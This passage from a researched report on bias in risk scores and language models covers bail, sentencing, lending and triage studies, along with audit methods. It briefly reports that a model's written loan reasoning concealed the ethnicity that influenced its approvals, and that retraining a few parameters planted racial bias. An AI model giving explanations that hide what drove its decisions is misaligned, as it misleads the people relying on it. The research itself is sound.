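The bank could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator. It assessed each person's own credit record, although many couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits. The spouse with the less extensive credit record got the lower limit. Often that spouse was not named on the mortgage, or had one credit card while the other had several.

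The regulator did criticize the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Federal law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, and the bank made customers wait six months to appeal. It dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits within days of the complaints.

The large sample makes this much better evidence than a few couples' experiences. But comparing men and women with similar credit records cannot show whether those records predict repayment equally well for both. At the lender that Coots and colleagues audited, the same inputs slightly overstated women's risk. To find out whether this happened with the Apple Card, the regulator would have had to compare how often men and women with the same estimated risk later missed payments.

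## How judges use risk scores

The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited let software make every decision, so errors in its risk model directly affected what borrowers paid. In a criminal court, by contrast, a judge can follow a risk score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for one group than for another.

Suppose a calibrated score puts 100 Black and 100 White defendants in its lowest risk group, and the court's rules recommend releasing all of them without bail. Judges follow the recommendation for 90 of the White defendants and 70 of the Black defendants. Three times as many Black defendants have to find money for bail, although their risk is the same, and an audit of the score alone would find nothing wrong. Judges can also correct for a bad score. Doctors could have done this with the care-management score, but mostly did not.

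### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version from March 2011, which had 12 questions and a maximum score of 24 points. Someone with another case pending (7 points), a missed hearing (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate range. One felony conviction would have added a point and made the same person high risk. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

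About 90% of defendants scored as low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to leave jail. In June 2011 the state legislature required judges to consider the score and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges could still set bail as they liked.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). She told the reporters that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 points. It rose by 4, perhaps partly because some people who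 no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it and been released anyway.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants who scored below 14, and so got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation raised the share of White defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4. Before the law, Black and White defendants with the same score had been about equally likely to avoid money bail. After it, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants scored as high risk.

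Most of the gap in Kentucky arose in some way other than judges overriding the recommendation whenever the defendant was Black. Suppose two judges each release 30% of defendants without money bail before the law, and afterwards each treats Black and White defendants alike.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 900 | 100 | 50% |
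| City judge | 600 | 400 | 35% |
| **Both judges, White defendants** | **1,500** | | **44%** |
| **Both judges, Black defendants** | | **500** | **38%** |

A 6-point gap appears even though neither judge treats defendants differently by race. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had found a similar result for pretrial release. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants.

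It is unclear why. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties expected more blame if they released someone who then committed a crime. But these counties also tend to be more urban, and the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for that. The result for defendants is the same either way, but a state that wants to close the gap would do more by getting city judges to follow the recommendation than by looking for judges who apply it unequally.

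The recommendation seems to have worked mainly by changing incentives. A judge who releases someone gets the blame if that person commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person held in jail would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge could shift that blame to the legislature. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), tested this explanation on people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could see without the score that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

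Judges may also have done what the legislature asked, which would produce the same pattern. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised releases without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. The estimates use only a few months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula that March.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so a score below a cutoff came with a recommendation for an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely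 to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment received one. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, so overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. If judges had previously been poor at predicting who would reoffend, this shift in sentencing should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

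One reason was how judges treated young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so people under 23 tended to get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The table shows how incarceration and sentences changed for young defendants relative to older ones, and how Stevenson and Doleac estimate they would have changed if judges had followed every recommendation.

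| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges' overrides spared young people most of the score's effect. A researcher who counts only new offenses would classify many of these overrides as mistakes, although the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided it should not determine the punishment. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that if judges had followed the score strictly, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

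Judges' discretion did not protect Black defendants in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges sentenced them more harshly than White defendants with the same score. If judges had fully complied with the scores, they would have treated defendants with the same score alike, but Black defendants would still have had higher scores on average. The simulations suggest, without much certainty, that full compliance would also have widened the racial gap slightly.

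Virginia also scored people convicted of sex offenses, with the opposite aim. A high score allowed a judge to exceed the usual maximum in the sentencing guidelines, and the guidelines did not recommend a shorter sentence for any score. Yet incarceration rates and average sentences for this group fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky. If so, a reform can fail even when judges pay close attention to the scores.

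### The randomized trial in Dane County

Studies of Kentucky and Virginia have to separate the effect of the scores from everything else that changed at the time. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem because judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and not in others. Court staff calculated the scores for everyone who came before a judge for a first hearing after arrest. The judge received a printout of the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not tell in advance which number a case would get.

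The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The percentages here come from the paper's counts.

| Given a signature bond | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
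| White arrestees | 380 of 496 (77%) | 380 of 507 (75%) |
| Non-white arrestees | 325 of 447 (73%) | 325 of 441 (74%) |
| Men | 550 of 747 (74%) | 534 of 744 (72%) |
| Women | 155 of 196 (79%) | 171 of 204 (84%) |
| **All** | **705 of 943 (75%)** | **705 of 948 (74%)** |

The PSA made almost no difference overall. When Imai and colleagues compared arrestees who posed similar risks, they again found little effect on racial differences in the judges' decisions. They found some sign that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

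The trial's evidence on race is weak. In the table, the gap between White and non-white arrestees narrows from about 4 percentage points to about 1, but the trial had so few cases that the margin of error on that change is roughly 8 points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed an effect on the racial gap as large as the one in Kentucky. It also covered a single county and grouped all non-white arrestees together.

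Judges in the trial saw the PSA in about half of their cases, so they may have started to reason the same way in the other half, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The analysis also left out other conditions of release, such as monitoring. And a bail decision does not always determine whether someone is released, because some people pay cash bail, while others with a signature bond stay in jail on an immigration hold.

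A risk score may have more effect when it comes with practical help. In a supplement to their study of the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined a simple risk tool with reminder calls. The share of defendants released without bail rose from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed hearings.

### Judges compared with algorithms

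Measuring whether the PSA made the judges' decisions more accurate is harder than measuring whether it changed them, because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment still makes it possible to measure the change in errors.

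Suppose judges handle 2,000 cases and see a risk score in 1,000 of them, chosen at random. They give signature bonds to 750 people in each group. Without the score, 180 of the 750 miss a hearing, and with it, 160 do. In each group of 1,000, an unknown number of people, *T*, would miss a hearing if given a signature bond. *T* is about the same in both groups because the cases were assigned at random.

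| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed a hearing | 180 | 160 |
| Cash bail, would have missed a hearing | *T* − 180 | *T* − 160 |
| Cash bail, would have appeared | 430 − *T* | 410 − *T* |
| **Total errors (first and third rows)** | **610 − *T*** | **570 − *T*** |

The score prevents 40 errors whatever the value of *T*. In the real trial, 705 people in each group received signature bonds. Of these, 218 missed a hearing when the judge had not seen the PSA, and 221 when the judge had. There were 211 new crimes without the PSA and 202 with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy, although judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often.

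The researchers also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, as would following a large language model's. The judges disagreed with the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because it recommended cash bail and they preferred a signature bond. Following the PSA's recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it.

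Other evidence supports using the algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that decided whom to detain before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, and could also reduce racial disparities.

Economists have since studied what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which helped the economists estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

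These findings can be reconciled because they concern different questions. The research on overrides compared how well judges and tools choose whom to release when the number of releases stays the same. The Dane County recommendations would have changed that number because they called for cash bail more often. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if officials attach a harsh recommendation to too low a score. A county with that problem could change the recommendation without changing how the tool scores people.

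The 90% figure is still a strong reason to doubt that human review alone will correct an algorithm's errors. Courts could record the reason for each override, compare results between judges, and learn from those whose overrides work. They would also have to decide which overrides serve legitimate aims other than preventing crime, such as leniency toward the young.

### *State v. Loomis* and the secret formula

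Defendants can check the PSA's arithmetic, but not that of COMPAS, whose maker treats the formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to this secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from police. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the score when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

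Loomis argued that using a score calculated by a secret method violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check his answers and the public records behind the score, though he could not see how COMPAS weighed them, and that the judge had other information besides the score.

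The court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. It also required judges to name other factors that independently support the sentence.

In Wisconsin, any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must carry a written warning. The warning must state that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that no one has yet validated them on the state's population. It must also state that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk, and that the developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

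These warnings probably do little to prevent errors. A judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for the person in court. Some judges may respond by ignoring every score and others by ignoring the warnings, which could add to the kind of differences between judges that widened the racial gap in Kentucky. A paragraph of warnings is also unlikely to give a trial judge a better understanding of COMPAS than the *Loomis* court had. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in that case, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool had been a significant problem.

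The requirement to name other factors is also easy to meet. Almost every case file contains a criminal record or a serious charge that could justify the sentence, and the judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but neither he nor an appeals court could test that claim. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac could detect the scores' influence only by comparing many defendants on either side of a cutoff.

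A warning with numbers would be more useful. In Broward County, Florida, 55% of the Black defendants and 49% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged were arrested again within two years, according to Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's data. These figures tell a judge roughly how much weight to give a flag. Wisconsin could calculate the same figures for its own defendants, by race and sex, without requiring the company to reveal its formula.

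## Language models asked about loans, patients and defendants

Judges see COMPAS scores, which predict a specific outcome, such as a new offense. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can answer questions about defendants, patients and borrowers, although nobody built it for decisions about them. Its developers train it to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then adjust it using people's feedback on its answers.

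Obermeyer and colleagues found the error in the choice of target, but an auditor of a language model can't look there because nobody chose a target for the decision. A language model also processes all the text it receives, including a person's name and dialect, which a scoring formula would leave out. Its answer also depends on the wording of the request. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that racial gaps in the mortgage rates that models suggested were generally smaller when the request described the loan more fully.

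### Changing only the person's group

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change one characteristic of the person, such as race, and keep the rest of the case the same. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names that suggested different races, and found substantial differences in how often the employers called back.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name is an imperfect signal of race because it can also suggest class or ancestry. Stating the person's race avoids that problem but makes the test less realistic, since a lender would rarely put race in the request. Stating race may also draw out a model's least biased answers, because developers train models to avoid obvious racial bias.

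### Mortgage applications in 2024

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, marking the applicant as Black or White and setting the credit score at 640, 715 or 790. For each version, they asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In two further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a name or a city.

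| Signal of race | Approval gap, in percentage points | Interest rate gap, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City with a large or small Black population | not significant | 6 |

All the gaps put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The best-known result is that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Changing the applicant's race from White to Black reduced the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points. Raising the credit score by 61 points increased the rate by 4.3 percentage points, so offsetting the reduction would take about twice that increase in score.

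The racial gap in approvals looks especially large when expressed in credit-score points. GPT-4 Turbo approved 91% of the applications, so the score had little effect on approval, and only a big change in score could match the effect of race. The score had more effect on interest rates, where the racial gap was equivalent to about 30 points. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the average gap was equivalent to about 52 points for approval and a little over 20 for interest rates.

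The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 would have paid about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical White borrower. More advanced models were not reliably fairer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 points, much larger than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet's.

### Newer models and loans

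These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models often show no gap or favor Black applicants. For *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. All applicants had the same income, the same savings and a credit score of 680. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White applicants on average, and 14 of the 18 models, though not Claude Sonnet 5, rated them higher.

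Women and people with degrees also got higher ratings. White men without degrees averaged 75.9, the lowest of the eight groups, while Black women with degrees averaged 78.8. Such small differences would change few decisions unless a lender set its threshold close to these ratings. Chupilkin tested only one set of finances, those of a fairly solid borrower. Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among risky applicants, so the newer models might treat those applicants differently.

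*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a larger preference in an individual model. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority, but its written reasoning mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included doubts about a janitor's stated income of $156,564 a year when the application gave one ethnicity, but not when it gave the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity mattered.

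In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in approvals, but the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer differed systematically between Black and White names. Adding a magnified version of that difference to those internal numbers as the model processed an application could reverse its decision.

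That intervention increased the difference to at least five times its normal size, so it shows that information about race could affect decisions, not that it normally does. Small changes also brought the bias back, which is a more practical concern. The researchers created a consistent racial bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of adjustable numbers. Having another language model repeatedly revise the instructions also produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even without an explicit request for biased decisions.

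A lender might use a language model for a smaller task than approving loans, such as checking where an applicant's bank deposits came from. *MortarBench* (2026) asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin, varying the language of the sender's name. The models flagged 15.7% of cases with English names and 74.0% of those with other names. The word "could" encouraged guessing, since almost anyone's deposit could be foreign. But a lender that acted on the answers might demand extra paperwork from immigrants' families, which a test of loan approvals alone would not detect.

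These experiments do not show that anyone lost a loan. Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models for underwriting, and National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about new mortgages. Tripathy and Buckmann write that language models are still not standard as standalone credit models, and that when predicting from tables of financial data they usually do less well than conventional models. Lenders are more likely to use them to extract facts from documents for a conventional model.

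### Emergency patients

Doctors already use language models much more directly. Every day, tens of thousands of American physicians use OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature. In a late-2024 survey of 150 health care leaders, 85% were exploring generative AI or had already adopted it, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*.

The largest experiment in this field appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. They presented each case in 32 versions, one with no information about the patient's social background and 31 that added details such as race, income or housing status. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a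 mental health assessment.

The largest differences were in mental health recommendations. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). The models also directed Black and homeless patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or no tests for low- and middle-income patients.

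Omar and colleagues tested whether these differences had medical grounds by comparing each answer with what physicians recommended and with the same model's answer when it had no information about the patient's background. The comparison with the model's own answer shows that the added detail caused the change. The physicians' recommendations help determine which answer was wrong, since a gap in scans between rich and poor patients could mean the models recommend too few for the poor or too many for the rich. The researchers concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of this size.

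This is more convincing for race and sexual orientation than for housing. A doctor may have good reasons to treat a homeless patient differently, for example by keeping someone with an infected wound in the hospital because they have nowhere clean to recover. The comparison with physicians accounts for some of these reasons, but physicians can be biased too.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied a similar test to OpenEvidence, using 100 emergency cases. The tool's advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across patient backgrounds. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers for homeless patients and 47% for Black transgender women, compared with 9% when the case gave no background. Basing answers on published research did not remove this disparity and may even contribute to it, because research that finds more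 mental illness in a group could lead a model to recommend screening everyone in that group, including patients with an unrelated injury such as a broken wrist.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of OpenAI's health service for consumers. In cases that required a doctor within two days or an emergency room, the service's advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for patients whose race it was not given, according to the paper's supplement. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a large one. There was a clearer problem for patients in general, as the service failed to recommend the emergency room in 33 of 64 answers about a worsening asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes.

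In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made GPT-5 choose which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as a place in a complex care program. They told it that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. It chose a Black patient over an otherwise equivalent White patient 66% of the time, and an Indigenous patient over a White one 81% of the time. It chose a person with a high-status job over an hourly worker 31% of the time.

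Forcing a choice between otherwise equal patients exaggerates a preference, because even a slight one can decide the result. Order also affected the choices, and the patient presented first won 77% of all comparisons. But GPT-5 also gave Black patients priority scores about 13 points higher out of 100, so race was more than a tiebreaker. Some people would defend giving priority to groups that have had worse access to care, but a hospital that wants such a policy should adopt it openly rather than acquire it by accident with software.

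These studies measured the models' advice, not what happened to patients. Doctors may ignore an unnecessary recommendation for a mental health assessment, or may never ask the question that produced it. Harm is more plausible here than in lending because OpenEvidence is widely used, but documenting that harm would require patients' records.

### Dialect and writing style

People can reveal their race by how they speak or write. African American English has its own grammar, in which "he be working" means he usually works. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in this dialect or in standard American English, without stating the speaker's race, and asked for decisions about the speaker.

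The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that language models were more likely to suggest that speakers of African American English should be convicted of crimes and sentenced to death. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for these speakers. Training with human feedback could make models more positive about Black people when the text mentioned race openly, but it did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect.

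The hypothetical trials gave the models no information except how the person spoke. A real case file contains evidence, which might make dialect matter much less. Still, the finding limits what the newer loan tests can show, because a model that rates applicants labeled "Black" slightly higher might rate applicants who write in African American English lower.

Whether current models would show the same bias in criminal cases is still an open question. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) includes simulated trials based on the work of Hofmann and colleagues, but its main method changes a model's internal representation of race rather than the defendant's dialect.

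The closest recent evidence comes from banking. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite real complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems, including GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints that seemed to come from an older, college-educated or higher-class writer did slightly better, but the chance of getting money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups.

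Individual decisions were less stable. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, one got money and the other did not in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the system. This is unfair to the customer who loses out, even if it happens equally often in every group. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact by mistake, but decisions still differed between versions when two independent models found no such change. The study did not include African American English, and its findings on complaints about bank fees may not apply to murder cases.

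None of these experiments involved a court, and they document no defendant whom a judge convicted or sentenced on a language model's advice.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the request. Bowen and colleagues repeated their test with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In another version, they told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair lending laws.

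| Instruction | Approval gap, in percentage points | Interest rate gap, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 35 |
| Use no bias | about 0 | 14 |
| Comply with fair lending laws | about 2.5 | about 25 |

The plain instruction worked better than the legal one, but neither eliminated the gap in interest rates, so a lender that checked only approvals would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

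Results in medicine are less consistent. Instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o in the study by Omar and colleagues, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, gave six leading models the case of an invented epilepsy patient, described as either rich or poor. The models made the right diagnosis in 58% of answers for the rich patient and 13% for the poor one. Telling them to ignore clinically irrelevant information reduced the gap from 45 to 27 percentage points.

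The instruction had opposite effects on different models, which the average doesn't show. With it, Gemini 3 Pro went from diagnosing the poor patient correctly in none of its answers to doing so in all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse. One invented patient isn't enough to show how often either effect occurs, but a hospital can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

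Rewriting the text can remove some signals before the model decides. Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain, polite style, which reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class by 94% and 87% and barely weakened the model's response to relevant facts. But the same rewriting reversed two of another system's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable.

Withholding race is probably safer than asking a model to ignore it. Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo suggest interest rates for 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores. After accounting for credit risk, they found no racial gap in the rates unless the request stated the borrower's race. Black borrowers then got substantially higher rates, although they fell behind on payments no more often than White borrowers. Lenders can usually withhold names too, but a doctor can't always leave out that a patient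 is homeless, since it may determine whether the treatment is possible.

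## Checks at each stage of software development

A hospital or lender that buys a language model can test little besides its answers, while a team that builds its own scoring system can start looking for faults when it decides what the system is for. The table lists the checks in order of development, and the last column names a case that each check could have caught.

| Stage | Check | Who can do it | What a failure looks like | Case |
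|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Map the whole decision, including rules that apply before the score | Managers, with staff and people the system will affect | A rule turns people away before anyone assesses them | Earnest's refusal of applicants without a green card |
| Choice of target | Compare scores with several outcomes besides the target | Developers, or a buyer with its own records | Groups with equal scores differ in what the buyer cares about | The care-management score that predicted cost |
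| Data | Compare records with a more reliable measurement, group by group | Data engineers and specialists in the field | Records are less accurate for one group | Pulse oximeters that read too high on darker skin |
| Inputs | Remove one input at a time and compare accuracy and gaps | Developers, or an auditor with the model | An input widens a gap and barely improves prediction | College default rates in Earnest's score |
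| Model test | Change only race or sex and count changed decisions | Anyone who can run the system | Decisions change | GPT-4 Turbo's worse loan terms for Black applicants |
| Model test | Compare error rates, with confidence intervals | Anyone with scores and outcomes | A gap is too large to be chance | COMPAS's unequal false positive rates |
| Release | Compare decisions about people with the same score | The court, hospital or lender | Staff follow the score more often for one group | Kentucky's bail recommendations |
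| Monitoring | Repeat the tests on new data | The same organization, or a regulator | A gap grows after release | PATTERN's overstatement of Black men's risk |

Researchers have concentrated on implementation and testing. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped, 46 dealt with implementation and 38 with testing, but only 7 with planning, 7 with deployment and 9 with maintenance. Only 6 covered the definition of the problem, which is where the care-management score went wrong, before anyone had trained a model.

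### Comparing scores with other outcomes

To test the choice of target, an auditor groups people by score and compares several outcomes among people with equal scores.

Preventing flight and violent crime are among the few accepted reasons for holding someone before trial, but tools such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predict missed hearings rather than flight. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that people also miss hearings because of work, scheduling or transportation problems.

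| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a hearing (the target) | 30% | 30% |
| Still missing after 60 days | 9% | 3% |
| Arrested for a violent offense | 4% | 4% |

The score predicts missed hearings equally well for both groups, but people in group B are only a third as likely to flee. If the court detained everyone with this score, it would stop 90 people from fleeing for every 1,000 it held from group A, but only 30 for every 1,000 from group B. Text reminders or free childcare at court would be better for most of the people who wouldn't flee.

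At least one of the extra outcomes has to come from a different source than the target. New arrests and new convictions both depend on whom the police arrest, so both could be wrong in the same way. The audit of the care-management score used laboratory results for this purpose. In criminal justice, some researchers add self-reported offenses, which Bao and colleagues say helps measure crime more accurately. A hospital or court often already has such records and can run the comparison without seeing the vendor's formula.

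### Changing only race or sex

Galhotra and colleagues built a program, Themis, that automates this test. The tester gives Themis a list of the system's inputs and the values each can take. Themis generates applications, runs each one through the system, then changes only the chosen characteristic and runs it again. The causal discrimination score is the share of applications for which the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct decision, because the test only checks whether the two decisions match.

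Suppose Themis generates 1,000 loan applications, and changing the applicant from a man to a woman turns 60 approvals into refusals and 55 refusals into approvals. Sex determined the result in 115 cases, or 11.5%, but a comparison of approval rates for men and women would show a difference of only 0.5 percentage points because most of the changes cancel out.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision systems, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, built to treat men and women equally, had a gap of only 0.52% between them. A developer who checked only that gap would have considered the tree a success, but changing only the person's gender reversed its decision for 11.27% of inputs, and changing only race reversed it for 38.4%.

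Themis can also change several characteristics at once, which quickly produces a huge number of combinations. If changing race alone affects more decisions than the tester will tolerate, then any larger set of characteristics that includes race must affect at least as many, so Themis doesn't need to test it. In one experiment, skipping such sets reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average.

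Some generated applications may describe people who would never apply, such as a 19-year-old with a pension. A bank that cares mainly about its real customers can run the test on their applications instead. The result may be quite different, so the bank should report which set of applications it used.

When a model has no input for race, as in most lending, the tester has to change suspected proxies instead and may suspect the wrong ones. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tried this on artificial patient records with known proxies. Their check shifted the listed proxies toward another group's average to see whether they caused a gap. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. With the wrong list of proxies, a similar test identified none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated a failure.

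### Error rates in groups too small to judge

Suppose a hospital uses software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missed cases matter most because they delay treatment. Roy and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating septic shock to a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. The hospital therefore compares false negative rates, the share of sepsis cases the software misses, across patient groups.

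| Group | Patients with sepsis | Missed | False negative rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 18% to 22% |
| Native American patients | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| Native American patients, ten similar hospitals combined | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The hospital may have treated 500 Native American patients, but only those with sepsis count toward the rate of missed cases. If there were only ten, the interval could be so wide that the software might miss three-quarters of Native American patients with sepsis, or might serve them better than White patients. The audit should record this result as "unresolved" rather than "passed."

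Severe problems can go undetected in small groups. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the software would have to miss at least five of ten cases before the hospital could conclude that its miss rate for the group was above 20%. With 100 cases, 28 misses would be enough. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such minimums for selection rates. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same built-in gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120.

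The simplest formula for a confidence interval is also unreliable in small groups. If the software missed none of ten cases, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0% for the miss rate, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. An exact calculation gives 0% to 31%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that standard approximations became more reliable from about 200 people in its simulations.

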